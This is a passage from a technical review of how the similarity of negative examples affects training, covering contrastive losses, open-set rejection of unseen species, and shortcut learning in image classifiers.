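Many of the pairs at the other end, which the network placed in nearly opposite directions, are related classes. The Ibizan hound and the keeshond, both dogs, had an average similarity of −0.59, and the macaw and the ruddy turnstone, both birds, −0.56. In general, the hardest 5% of negatives were closer to the anchor in the WordNet tree than the other 95%. Among the easier half, though, the trend reversed, and the very easiest were almost as closely related to the anchor as the hard ones. Cai and colleagues could not explain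 why. Discarding negatives that are easy for the current model may therefore remove related classes, such as other breeds of dog.

### Three grades of wrong answer

To compare grades of similarity directly, a researcher has to fix them before training instead of reading them off the model. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, did this with text. They trained language models on multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, using three grades of wrong answer. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", where the correct answer is table salt, the grades were:

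- near: another option from the same question, such as "salt water"
- middle: a wrong answer to a different science question, such as "reduce the energy requirements"
- far: text from an unrelated test, such as "is playing the piano"

They trained one copy of the model on correct answers and another on wrong ones. To answer a test question, the combined system picks the option with the largest difference between the two log-likelihoods:

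$$\text{score}=\log p_{\text{correct}}(\text{answer})-\log p_{\text{wrong}}(\text{answer})$$

This has the same form as the log-ratio that an ideal image classifier computes, except that two models estimate the two densities separately.

Mistral-7B, an open language model, answered 60% of the test questions correctly before this training and 66% after training on correct answers alone. Adding a copy of the model trained on far negatives raised accuracy to about 70%, and adding one trained on near negatives, which were more plausible wrong answers, raised it to 81%.

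Hamdan and Yuret also tracked how the two copies rated different kinds of answer during training. The copy trained on correct answers rated correct answers higher but barely lowered its rating of plausible wrong ones. The copy trained on wrong answers learned to pick out the plausible wrong ones, and it also rated correct answers lower, although it had never seen any. Most of the improvement came early, with nearly 15 points added by going from 64 to 128 wrong answers. A few dozen wrong answers contain little science, so Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the knowledge was already in the model and that training on negatives taught it to use that knowledge.

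Another explanation is that the model learned how test writers phrase wrong options. The near negatives in training came from the same source as the wrong options in the test, so learning that phrasing would have helped only the near grade. The study also concerns text, where a pretrained model may already encode the right answer. An image network that has never learned to detect a bill mark lacks such information.

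### Turning up the weight of hard negatives

InfoNCE already favours hard negatives. Its derivative with respect to the similarity $s_i$ of one negative is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i}=\frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{e^{s_0/\tau}+e^{s_1/\tau}+\dots+e^{s_K/\tau}}$$

The denominator is the same for every negative, so the push on each negative is proportional to $e^{s_i/\tau}$. A designer can increase the emphasis on similar negatives by giving each negative an extra weight proportional to $e^{\beta s_i}$, where $\beta$ is a hardness parameter. At $\beta=0$, this extra weight is the same for all negatives.

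Suppose a plain-billed bird has a similarity of 0.8 to the anchor, a heron 0.5 and a kitchen 0.1. The weights are then:

| $\beta$ | Plain-billed bird | Heron | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 45% | 33% | 22% |
| 5 | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| 10 | 95% | 5% | 0.1% |

The loss already pushes harder on more similar negatives, and these weights multiply that effect, so the push on a negative grows as $e^{(\beta+1/\tau)s_i}$. Setting $\beta$ to 5 at a temperature of 0.2 divides the push among the negatives just as a temperature of 0.1 would without extra weights. Unlike lowering the temperature, raising $\beta$ doesn't change the positive's term. Both settings can also affect which features a network learns.

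A large $\beta$ is risky when some negatives are mislabelled. Suppose a marked bird with a similarity of 0.95 is wrongly added to the three negatives. Its share of the weight is 25% at $\beta=0$, 63% at $\beta=5$ and 81% at $\beta=10$, so at the highest setting most of the training signal pushes the model in the wrong direction. This probably explains why removing the hardest 0.1% of negatives helped Cai and colleagues more at a temperature of 0.07 than at 0.2, since a lower temperature also gives the hardest negatives more weight.

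### When the hardest negatives break training

Correctly labelled negatives can also be too hard, at least for the triplet loss. Training on the hardest negatives often ends in collapse, where the network gives every image nearly the same embedding. In FaceNet, Schroff and colleagues therefore trained on "semi-hard" negatives, which are similar to the anchor but less similar than the positive is.

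Training can push the network toward collapse because collapse lowers the loss when a negative is closer than the positive. If all images sit at one point, both distances in a triplet are zero and the loss equals the margin, 0.2. For a marked bird whose positive lies at a squared distance of 0.5, a plain-billed bird at 0.3 gives a loss of 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.4, which collapse would halve. A semi-hard negative at 0.6 gives a loss of 0.1, which collapse would double. The loss of a semi-hard triplet is always below the margin, so collapse always raises it.

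Xuan, Stylianou and colleagues (2020), in *Hard negative examples are hard, but useful*, worked out what a single training step does to a triplet. They describe each triplet by two cosine similarities, $S_{ap}$ between anchor and positive and $S_{an}$ between anchor and negative. For clarity they use a loss without a margin:

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{S_{ap}}}{e^{S_{ap}}+e^{S_{an}}}$$

A training step moves the positive towards the anchor, the negative away from the anchor, and the anchor towards the positive and away from the negative. This causes two problems when the negative is very close to the anchor.

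First, embeddings have a fixed length, so only their direction matters. If the negative points almost the same way as the anchor, pushing it straight away from the anchor mostly shortens it, and restoring its length undoes the change. For a small step of size $\eta$, and if the positive and the negative lie in unrelated directions from the anchor, their formulas reduce to

$$\Delta S_{ap}\approx 2\eta\,(1-S_{ap}^2),\qquad \Delta S_{an}\approx -2\eta\,(1-S_{an}^2)$$

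If the positive has a similarity of 0.6 and the negative, a plain-billed bird, has a similarity of 0.95, the positive's similarity rises by 1.28η, while the negative's falls by only 0.20η. If the negative were instead a heron with a similarity of 0.5, its similarity would fall by 1.5η.

The second problem is that training cannot move one embedding by itself. It changes the network's weights, and similar images respond to the change in similar ways. When the anchor moves towards its positive, a look-alike beside it tends to come along. Xuan and colleagues call this entanglement and model it by adding part of one change to the other:

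$$\Delta S_{an}^{\text{total}}=\Delta S_{an}+p\,S_{ap}S_{an}\,\Delta S_{ap}$$

Here $p$ is the strength of the entanglement, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). In the example, the plain-billed bird's total change is −0.20η + 0.73pη. If $p$ is above about 0.27, the step meant to separate the two birds brings them closer together. The heron moves away from the anchor even at $p=1$.

The entanglement formula is only a rough model, but real training on birds and cars followed its predictions. Within the first dozen steps, triplets with the hardest negatives moved towards the point where both similarities equal 1. This happened in datasets where many triplets started with the negative closer than the positive, which is common in fine-grained datasets.

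Cai and colleagues mention another explanation, which Chao-Yuan Wu and colleagues gave in 2017. Wu's group found that mining the hardest negatives hurt metric learning, and attributed this to gradients that vary more from step to step. They recommended choosing harder negatives but not the hardest.

#### A loss that can use them

Semi-hard selection avoids collapse by leaving out the pairs that the network most needs to separate. When Xuan and colleagues examined the negatives each method chose at the end of training, semi-hard selection was still picking fairly random birds and cars. They suggest that the true look-alikes may have started out closer to the anchor than the positive was, so the rule never selected them.

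Their remedy keeps the hardest negatives but changes the loss. When the negative is closer to the anchor than the positive is, the loss becomes $\lambda S_{an}$, with $\lambda$ set to 1. This loss doesn't include the positive, so nothing pulls the anchor and the negative along together. All other triplets keep the ordinary loss.

They compared this method with semi-hard selection on the same network, using the nearest-neighbour measure Recall@1:

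| Dataset | Semi-hard negatives | Hardest negatives, changed loss |
|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 56.7% | 57.7% |
| Cars | 67.9% | 73.4% |
| Products from online shops | 81.0% | 81.9% |
| Clothing | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| Hotel rooms, same hotel | 18.8% | 29.2% |

The gain was largest where many triplets late in training still had a negative that was closer to the anchor than the positive was. Hotel rooms had a large share of such triplets and clothing had few. The gain on birds was only one point, which chance or tuning could explain.

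The changed loss also seemed to make the network rely more on details in the car images. Xuan and colleagues mapped which parts of two pictures made their embeddings similar. The similarity was spread over the whole car after semi-hard training, but was concentrated on parts such as the headlights with the changed loss. These maps cover only a few examples.

The changed loss does not correct for mislabelled negatives. If a marked bird is labelled as plain-billed, the term $\lambda S_{an}$ will push it away from its own species, and no other term will counteract that push.

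### How many near negatives in the mixture?

A classifier needs far negatives as well as near ones, or it may mistake a kitchen with a dark spot for the target bird. The mix it needs depends partly on the loss. Suppose the negatives are one plain-billed bird and 999 kitchens. Before training, all of them are about equally similar to the anchor, so the bird receives 0.1% of the total push on the negatives. Later, when the bird's similarity is 0.8 and the kitchens' is 0.1, the bird's share under InfoNCE is 96% at a temperature of 0.07, 52% at 0.1, and 3% at 0.2.

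At a temperature of 0.2, plain-billed birds would receive half of the push if they made up about 3% of the negatives. Once training had lowered their similarity to 0.4, they would have to make up about 18% to keep that half, so no fixed share of look-alikes has the same influence throughout training.

In the SAM 3 experiments, the first few hard negatives per image brought most of the gain. Giakoumoglou, Floros and colleagues (2025) varied both the share and the hardness of negatives in contrastive pretraining in *Fake & Square*. For each anchor, they took the embeddings of the 256, 512 or 1,024 hardest negatives and made artificial embeddings from them, for example by blending them with the anchor's embedding or adding noise. They then mixed these artificial negatives with the ordinary ones in fixed proportions.

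One experiment varied the hardness and share of artificial negatives for two image networks, DeiT and Swin, using a 100-class subset of ImageNet. DeiT's accuracy depended on both factors, while Swin gained steadily across the settings. The best mixture for one network may therefore be a poor one for another, even on the same images.

The effects were small in the longer runs. Artificial negatives lowered DeiT's accuracy from 79.36% to 78.96% and raised Swin's from 83.90% to 84.04%. When Giakoumoglou and colleagues added generated images to the training data, DeiT reached 81.86% without artificial negatives and 82.12% with them, so nearly all of the improvement over 79.36% came from the generated images.

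One reason may be that the network already had plenty of hard negatives. Another may be mislabelled negatives. Because the pretraining uses no labels, some of the hardest negatives show the anchor's own class, and blending these with the anchor produces more mislabelled negatives. A labelled collection of plain-billed birds has neither problem, so these results are little help in deciding how many such birds the group should include.

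### Does the order matter?

Cai and colleagues suggest starting with many easy negatives and moving on to hard ones, but they did not test this. Such a schedule may not add much. A fixed mixture already produces a similar order because far negatives lose their influence during training, and so does mining when it selects new negatives with the current model.

The risk of collapse is a better argument for delaying the hardest negatives, but whether the network collapses depends on the loss. Xuan and colleagues trained on the hardest negatives from the first step with a modified loss, and the network did not collapse. None of these experiments presented the same negatives in different orders, so we don't yet know whether an easy-to-hard schedule helps with look-alikes.

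#### What animals learn from easy and hard examples

Research on animals further supports the idea. In 1952 Lawrence studied what psychologists now call the easy-to-hard effect, or transfer along a continuum. For example, an animal that first learns to distinguish two very different levels of brightness later does better on two similar levels than an animal that has practised only on the similar ones. Researchers have found the effect in dogs, rats, pigeons and octopuses. One report instead found an advantage from starting with hard items, but four experiments in *Initial training with difficult items does not facilitate category learning* (2018) indicate that this was a false positive. However, the easy and hard problems in these studies usually involve the same dimension, such as brightness, whereas telling a grebe from a kitchen gives a network no practice with bill marks. A closer equivalent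 would be to start with birds whose bills differ strongly from the target's, then move to subtler differences.

Roberts and Mazmanian (1988) varied the similarity of the negatives by training pigeons, squirrel monkeys and people to pick out kingfishers among other birds, birds among other animals, and animals among pictures without animals. Vonk (2013) reports in *Matching based on biological categories in Orangutans (Pongo abelii) and a Gorilla* that people found all three tasks easy, while pigeons and monkeys had trouble with the second. Collet, Fize and VanRullen (2015) report instead, in *Contextual Congruency Effect in Natural Scene Categorization*, that the trained animals did well at every level but transferred poorly to new pictures. They point out that 36 to 40 pairs of training pictures may have been too few, so the animals could have memorised individual pictures. In both accounts,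 difficulty did not simply increase with the similarity of the negatives. Kingfishers have a consistent, striking appearance, whereas birds come in many shapes, so the variety of the positives may have mattered as much as the choice of negatives.

Later work with pigeons supports the idea that the particular pictures matter. *Mechanisms of object recognition* reports that the visual similarity between categories predicted whether pigeons learned narrow or broad categories faster, and that training with more examples slowed learning but improved transfer to new images. Cook, Wright and Drachman (2013), in *Categorization of birds, mammals, and chimeras by pigeons*, found that pigeons trained to separate drawings of birds from drawings of mammals relied mainly on the angle of the body, which was mostly diagonal in the birds and horizontal in the mammals. That difference was enough for those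 negatives, but it would not have helped the pigeons tell one species of bird from another in the same posture.

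## Does training on look-alikes help a classifier reject look-alikes it has never seen?

Suppose a third species of grebe arrives on the lake, and the training set has no photographs of it. It is an unknown class, one the classifier was not trained on as either a target or a negative. Open-set recognition is the task of naming known classes while rejecting unknown ones. Unknown classes are common in nature. *Open-Insect* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 86% of land species have never been described. Of the more than two million species in the standard catalogue, only 65% have a record in the main shared database of sightings.

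Training on look-alikes helps a classifier reject an unseen look-alike if the same feature rules out both. A network trained with plain-billed birds as negatives learns to use the bill mark, so it should also reject a third species with a plain bill. But if the third species has a dark bill tip that sets off the mark detector, the three-detector classifier would score it just like a marked bird, whichever negatives it was trained on.

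### Two ways to train on negatives

A classifier that names several classes can reject an image when its highest probability falls below a threshold. This requires no extra negatives. Researchers who do have some, which they often call outliers, usually train on them in one of two ways. They either add an output for "other" or push the classifier towards giving every known class the same probability. For a classifier of 116 dog breeds, the target values are:

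| Training image | With an extra class | With uniform output |
|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 1 for beagle, 0 for the other breeds and for "other" | 1 for beagle, 0 for the other breeds |
| Fox | 1 for "other", 0 for every breed | 1/116 for every breed |

With $K$ known classes and $q_c$ for the probability of class $c$, the loss for one negative is

$$L_{\text{extra}}=-\log q_{K+1},\qquad L_{\text{uniform}}=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log q_c$$

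The uniform loss is smallest when every $q_c$ equals $1/K$. After either kind of training, the system can reject an image if no known class scores above the threshold.

### Three tests on ImageNet

Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2022), in *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*, compared both methods with an ordinary classifier. They divided ImageNet classes in three ways:

| Protocol | Known | Negative | Unknown |
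|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116 dog breeds | 67 other four-legged animals | 166 non-animal classes |
| 2 | 30 hunting dogs | 31 other hunting dogs | 55 other four-legged animals |
| 3 | 151 mixed classes | 97 mixed classes | 164 mixed classes |

The networks were trained on known and negative classes, then tested on new photographs of known, negative and unknown classes. Both methods were better than the ordinary classifier at rejecting the negative classes. Most of that advantage disappeared on unknown classes, although uniform output still helped in the first protocol.

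Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, extended the comparison to 15 combinations of training and scoring methods. One of their measures is AUROC, the chance that a random image of a known class gets a higher score than a random image from outside the known classes. Guessing gives 50%. With the highest probability as the score, the results were:

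| Protocol | Training | AUROC, negative classes | AUROC, unknown classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No negatives | 78.1% | 88.1% |
| 1 | Extra class | 95.7% | 88.8% |
| 1 | Uniform output | 99.3% | 96.6% |
| 2 | No negatives | 70.2% | 77.3% |
| 2 | Extra class | 86.5% | 76.2% |
| 2 | Uniform output | 91.8% | 81.8% |
| 3 | No negatives | 73.6% | 80.1% |
| 3 | Extra class | 83.9% | 81.0% |
| 3 | Uniform output | 91.2% | 83.4% |

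In the second protocol, training with uniform output added 21.6 points on the negative classes but only 4.5 on the unknown ones. The smaller gain disappeared when Bisgin and colleagues scored images by the largest logit instead of the highest probability. The network trained without negatives then reached 85.2% on the unknown classes, compared with 82.9% for the one trained with uniform output. Changing the score, which requires no extra training, therefore helped more than adding nearly 32,000 photographs of negatives.

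Bisgin and colleagues warn that AUROC ignores whether the classifier names known images correctly. They also measured the share of known images it names correctly when it wrongly accepts 10% of unknown ones. In the second protocol, that share rose from 44.0% to 47.6% with uniform output when they scored by probability, but fell from 50.1% to 49.7% when they scored by logit.

The extra class did worse than uniform output in most of these comparisons. Bisgin and colleagues suggest that it forces very different negatives into one region of the feature space, whereas uniform output only trains the network to respond weakly to them. But the poor results may partly come from how the negatives were weighted. In the first protocol, a negative counted as much as a dog photograph under uniform output, but only about one seventieth as much under the extra class, to balance the class sizes.

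These protocols can't isolate the effect of the negatives' similarity, because the known, negative and unknown classes all change from one protocol to the next. Negatives may have helped most in the first protocol because its unknown classes were so different from the known ones, or because its training set contained more than twice as many negatives as the second's. The second protocol is also a poor test of unseen look-alikes, because most of its unknown classes, which range from toy dogs to bison, resemble the known hunting dogs less than the negatives do. The third comes closer, since all three groups include dog breeds, but it mixes them with birds, furniture and fruit.

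### Mixing known images with far negatives

In *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) tested whether far negatives, which are easy to collect, are enough to teach a classifier to reject classes it has never seen. They used four fine-grained datasets, covering aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds. For each one, they held out some classes as close unknowns and used the other three datasets as distant unknowns. The negatives were web photographs, from which they had removed 491,000 pictures related to any of the four subjects.

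They set the threshold so that the classifier accepted 95% of known images, then counted the unknown images it rejected. In each cell below, the first figure is for distant unknowns and the second for close ones, averaged over three random choices of held-out classes:

| Known classes | No negatives | Far negatives, uniform output | Mixed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 71% / 21% | 99% / 20% | 99% / 29% |
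| Cars | 87% / 56% | 100% / 52% | 100% / 69% |
| Butterflies | 88% / 33% | 93% / 31% | 94% / 40% |
| Birds | 69% / 22% | 98% / 21% | 92% / 27% |

Training with far negatives made a bird classifier reject nearly all cars, aircraft and butterflies, but no more unseen birds than before. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues plotted the images in the network's feature space. The distant unknowns lay in a compact region surrounded by the far negatives, so training the network to be uncertain about the negatives also made it uncertain about those unknowns. The close unknowns were spread over a much wider area, often next to or inside the clusters of known classes, where there were no negatives.

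Their method, MixOE, fills this gap by combining a known image $x_{\text{in}}$ with a far negative $x_{\text{out}}$. It either blends the pixels or pastes a piece of one image into the other (the table gives the results for pasting). If a share $\lambda$ of the mixture comes from the known image, the target is

$$\tilde y=\lambda\,y_{\text{in}}+(1-\lambda)\,U$$

where $y_{\text{in}}$ is the known image's ordinary target and $U$ gives every known class the probability $1/K$. For a classifier of 200 bird species, a mixture of 60% bird and 40% kitchen has a target of 0.602 for the bird's species and 0.002 for each of the others. The network learns to lose confidence gradually as an image moves away from the known classes.

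MixOE improved the rejection of close unknowns on all four datasets, but the bird classifier still accepted 73% of photographs of unseen species. Some of the gain came from mixing itself, since rejection also improved, though by less, when Zhang and colleagues mixed known images only with each other.

### Near, middle and far negatives compared

A bird with a piece of kitchen pasted into it is not a natural look-alike. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared three grades of negatives more directly. Their known classes were the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images. They trained with uniform output on one set of negatives at a time, then tested every network on the same unknown images, from Tiny-ImageNet:

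| Negatives | AUROC, ResNet-50 | AUROC, Wide-ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 81.8% |
| Far: photographs of house numbers | 80.0% | 82.8% |
| Middle: CIFAR-10, another set of everyday objects and animals | 83.1% | 83.0% |
| Near: generated images | 84.4% | 85.6% |

Near negatives gave the best results and far negatives the worst with both networks, although middle and far negatives were only 0.2 points apart with the second network. Unlike the ImageNet protocols, this experiment changes only the negatives.

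Near negatives also helped with distant unknowns. With house numbers as the unknown class, the ResNet-50's AUROC was 81.0% without negatives, 83.0% with middle ones and 87.0% with near ones. When the unknowns were the nearer, generated images, middle negatives raised AUROC from 56.4% to only 62.6%, still not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Mukhoti and colleagues made the near negatives with an image generator, which they trained to produce images that were perceptually similar to the known ones and that several classifiers classified differently. The larger images they generated from ImageNet the same way contain patches of real objects in a strange order. A plain-billed grebe is a different kind of near negative, because it is a complete bird with one different detail. Tiny-ImageNet is also a general collection, so most of its classes are not look-alikes of the known ones. The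 ranking supports using nearer negatives, but it does not establish that training on one look-alike species helps a classifier reject another.

The benefit may depend on how closely the negatives match the unknown classes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) attributes the strong results of training on outliers largely to overlap between the training negatives and the unknown test images in feature space. It also reports that negatives covering the full range of possible unknowns are hard to find for large datasets. On the lake, the group can at least list the nearby species, so it can collect many of the likely look-alikes in advance.

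### Is a better ordinary classifier enough?

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) argue in *Open-Set Recognition* that much of the progress in rejecting unknown classes comes from better ordinary classification. Across several small datasets and three training methods, accuracy on the known classes correlated at 0.95 with AUROC for rejecting unknown ones. On ImageNet, across many kinds of network, the correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones.

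They then improved a standard classifier with longer training, more varied image alterations and other common techniques, and used the largest logit as the score. On Tiny-ImageNet, its AUROC rose from a previously reported 57.7% to 83.0%. When they gave a leading specialised method the same improvements, the average difference between the two across six tests was only 0.03 points.

Vaze and colleagues also built tests with easy and hard unknowns. For birds, they trained on 100 of the 200 species in CUB-200-2011 and graded the rest by how many labelled attributes, such as bill shape and breast colour, they shared with a known species. For ImageNet, they used distance in the category tree. The improved classifier had these results:

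| Known classes | AUROC, easy unknowns | AUROC, hard unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 88.3% | 79.3% |
| Aircraft | 90.7% | 82.3% |
| ImageNet | 78.7% | 72.8% |

For birds and aircraft, the hard column includes species or models of medium difficulty. A later specialised method, in *Revealing the Two Sides of Data Augmentation* (2024), improved on these results by about one to two points in most cases, for both easy and hard unknowns.

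This is good evidence against complicated rejection methods, but weaker evidence against collecting look-alikes. An ordinary bird classifier already trains on many near negatives, because its classes include similar species. If more look-alikes improve its accuracy, the correlation between accuracy and rejection suggests that they may also improve rejection. MixOE fits this pattern, since it also raised ordinary accuracy on birds by 1.4 points. But a correlation across different networks doesn't guarantee that making one network more accurate will improve its rejection, and higher accuracy has not closed the gap between easy and hard unknowns.

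In *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) use the term "familiarity trap" for the remaining problem, in which a classifier confidently gives a new species the name of a known species it closely resembles. They trained classifiers on 745 bird species or 1,501 insect species and sorted the unknown species into seven grades of taxonomic distance, starting with members of the same genus. Training with finer labels improved rejection even of distant unknown species. Finer labels supply similar-looking negatives, so this result indirectly supports training on look-alikes.

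Lang and colleagues also tried teaching the network broader groups, such as genus and family, alongside the species. This helped with distant unknowns but had little effect on close ones. Discouraging the network from representing the broader groups worked better for close unknowns, improving AUROC by up to 2% in relative terms. They suggest that the network then relies less on features that related species share.

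### Tests with thousands of moth species

The largest recent tests use real species as negatives. Chen and colleagues built Open-Insect from photographs of moths in three regions. For Central America, it has 636 known species and 4,000 auxiliary species as training negatives, with 20 photographs of each. The unknowns are 1,724 other moth species from the region and its surroundings, 4,662 from Australia, and a mixture of other insects and arachnids. The local moths include more close relatives of the known species than the Australian ones do.

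No auxiliary species appears in the test. Chen and colleagues also excluded auxiliary species from any genus that had unknown species but no known ones, because a network could otherwise learn to reject the whole genus. They compared 38 methods and found that the quality of the auxiliary data was crucial, and that the highest probability and scores derived from it remained hard to outperform.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUBE*, repeated the Central American test with a newer network, ConvNeXt-T. Their simplest method of using the auxiliary species finds the known species that each auxiliary photograph most resembles and lowers the total probability the network gives to those species. The full method, CUBE, gives each known species its own "not this species" output, and adds comparisons with auxiliary species and information from scientific names.

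| Training | AUROC, local moths | AUROC, Australian moths | AUROC, non-moths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known species only | 92.9% | 94.7% | 96.7% |
| Auxiliary species, simplest use | 94.9% | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| All auxiliary species in one extra class | 94.0% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| One extra class per auxiliary species | 95.0% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| MixOE | 95.0% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| CUBE | 95.8% | 98.7% | 99.1% |

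This is the most direct evidence that training on some species helps a classifier reject other, similar species. The benefit was smallest for the closest unknowns. The simplest use of auxiliary species closed 60% of the gap to a perfect AUROC for Australian moths, but only 28% for local ones. Neither study trained the same network on an equally large set of beetles or household objects, so it is unclear how much the similarity of the auxiliary moths mattered.

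Separate labels for the auxiliary species did one point better on local moths than a single "other" label. This is a reason for the group on the lake to record the species of every negative, which would also let it try both ways of labeling.

A harder test used 197 photographs from Barro Colorado Island in Panama, some showing species probably new to science. With thresholds that accepted 95% of known moths, the classifier with one extra class per auxiliary species mistook 22.8% of these unknown moths for known species. CUBE, the best of these systems, did so for 16.1%.

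### Large pretrained models

Large pretrained models offer another way to recognise unfamiliar classes, because they have learned from far more varied images. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that CLIP and DINOv2 detected unknown classes much better than networks pretrained on ImageNet, and that DINOv2 did better than CLIP when the classes were fine-grained. This comparison of pretraining does not show whether adding look-alikes would improve these models further.

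A model that matches images with text also needs a list of possible names. *TerraIncognita* (2025), a benchmark for discovering insect species, notes that such models are biased towards known classes because the list is limited. If the list for the lake contains only the marked and plain-billed grebes, an image of the third species will match one of those names best, so the system still needs a threshold to reject it.

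It is also hard to know which classes a pretrained model has never seen. Vaze and colleagues noticed that one network rejected supposedly unknown ImageNet classes unusually well, but its pretraining had included some of them. Lang and colleagues trained their networks from scratch to avoid this problem. The group on the lake would benefit from a model that had already seen the third grebe, but in a test of rejection, that exposure would make the model look better at handling new species than it is.

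## Do similar negatives stop a classifier from relying on shortcuts?

A classifier can reject a third species of grebe by its bill only if it has learned to use the bill. It may instead have learned to use something that usually appeared with the bill in the training photographs, such as water. Similar negatives can prevent this, but only for shortcuts they share with the target, as when both birds are photographed on water.

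In the earlier calculation, near negatives made the classifier ignore water because plain-billed birds appeared on water as often as marked ones. Suppose instead that most photographs of plain-billed birds come from a ringing station on the shore, so the water detector fires on only 10% of them. For a marked bird on land, the odds that it is the target are then

$$\frac{0.1}{0.9}\times\frac{0.95}{0.95}\times\frac{0.9}{0.1}=1$$

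which is a probability of 50%. A plain-billed bird on water also gets 50%, because the water multiplies the odds by nine and the missing mark divides them by nine. The two species look as alike as before, and only the place where people photographed them has changed.

Matching the habitats restores the mark:

| Share of plain-billed training birds on water | Marked bird on land | Plain-billed bird on water |
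|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 64% | 17% |
| 90%, as for marked birds | 90% | 10% |

The shares have to be equal, but they don't have to be high. If half of the birds of each species were on water, the results would be the same as in the last row.

Test photographs from the same sources would not reveal the problem, because with the shore photographs as negatives, a classifier that used only water would be right 90% of the time, as would one that used only the mark. A mismatch in habitat also makes the mark less useful to learn. By the compression measure described earlier, adding the mark saves 0.21 bits per image, so if adding it takes 1,000 bits, it would shorten the total description only after about 4,700 images instead of 1,900.

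Other properties of the scene can also be shortcuts, and so can differences in camera or source. For example, if the marked birds are in summer plumage and the plain-billed ones are in winter plumage, the classifier can separate them by colour without using the bill.

### A test with swapped habitats

Waterbirds, a standard test for this problem, consists of birds from CUB-200-2011 pasted onto photographs of land or water. The classifier labels each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In training, about 95% of the birds appear in their usual habitat. Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird type and background.

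Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, trained an ordinary network on this dataset with and without its 240 counter-examples (184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land). Worst-group accuracy was 74.9% with the counter-examples and 33.4% without them, which is worse than guessing. The counter-examples make up only 5% of the training set, so even a small number of negatives that share the target's habitat can greatly improve worst-group accuracy.

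### Camera traps and jaguars

Habitat causes similar errors outside artificial datasets. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used photographs from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest. They trained classifiers on 15 kinds of animal at some of the cameras, then tested them on new photographs from the same cameras and from nine others:

| Input | Error at familiar cameras | Error at new cameras |
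|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Animal cropped out | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Negatives photographed by the same camera as the positives share their background, but the background can still predict the species because each camera had its own mix of species. For example, one camera might photograph mostly bobcats and another mostly coyotes.

Cropping halved the error at new cameras, but it was still more than twice as high as at familiar ones. A crop contains some background, and the cameras also differ in lighting and image quality, so habitat may not explain the whole gap. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) describes new locations as a persistent difficulty and recommends testing at unseen sites before using a model in the field.

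The jaguars of the Brazilian Pantanal are a more extreme case of look-alikes. Individuals differ mainly in their coat patterns, so every other jaguar is a visually similar negative. Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues (2026) measured how much networks use the coat and the surroundings in *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* They made two versions of each test photograph, one with only the jaguar and one with the jaguar replaced by generated vegetation. For each version, they scored how well a network ranked other photographs of the same jaguar above photographs of different ones. They then divided the background score by the jaguar score. A ratio above 1 means that the network identifies the jaguar better from the background than from the animal itself.

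For 16 models not trained on this dataset, the ratio ranged from 0.52 to 1.17. Two of them had the same network design, but the one pretrained on wildlife had a ratio of 0.52 and the one pretrained on ImageNet had a ratio of 1.03.

Rueda-Toicen and colleagues then trained the wildlife model further on jaguar images with the backgrounds removed. The ratio of background score to jaguar score fell to 0.31 because the jaguar score rose from 0.29 to 0.47, while the background score hardly changed (0.151 to 0.148). Removing backgrounds from training images stops the loss from rewarding their use, but it may not remove background features that a pretrained network already has.

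### Exchanging one blind spot for another

Negatives that match the target's habitat are useful because they teach a classifier to ignore habitat, which is a shortcut. But the classifier also learns to ignore anything else the negatives share with the target, including features it needs for other comparisons. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) studied this trade-off in contrastive training in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*

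Their main dataset contains artificial images, each with one of ten colours, one of ten shapes and one of ten textures. They trained networks with InfoNCE on pairs of altered copies of an image, as Cai and colleagues did, and then tested how accurately a linear classifier could identify each property from the embeddings.

One study varied the difficulty of the task by changing the temperature and by giving similar negatives extra weight. When the task was easy, the networks represented colour well but shape and texture poorly. Making it harder improved their representation of shape and texture but worsened that of colour. Texture was always easier to read from the embeddings than shape.

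Across 33 networks trained with different settings, those with a lower loss made fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture, so a lower loss did not mean that a network had learned more of the three properties. On a second dataset, which placed copies of a handwritten digit over a photograph of an object, networks with a lower loss recognised the digit better and the object worse.

#### Why shared features disappear

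Robinson and colleagues explain these results with two propositions. They assume that the features are independent and evenly distributed, and that the number of negatives is unlimited. Apart from a constant, InfoNCE then becomes

$$\frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-f(x^+)\|^2+\mathbb{E}\log\mathbb{E}\,e^{f(x^+)\cdot f(x^-)/\tau}$$

where $x^+$ is the positive for image $x$, $x^-$ is a negative and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. The first term is smallest when an image and its altered copy have the same embedding. The second is smallest when the embeddings of different images spread evenly over the sphere.

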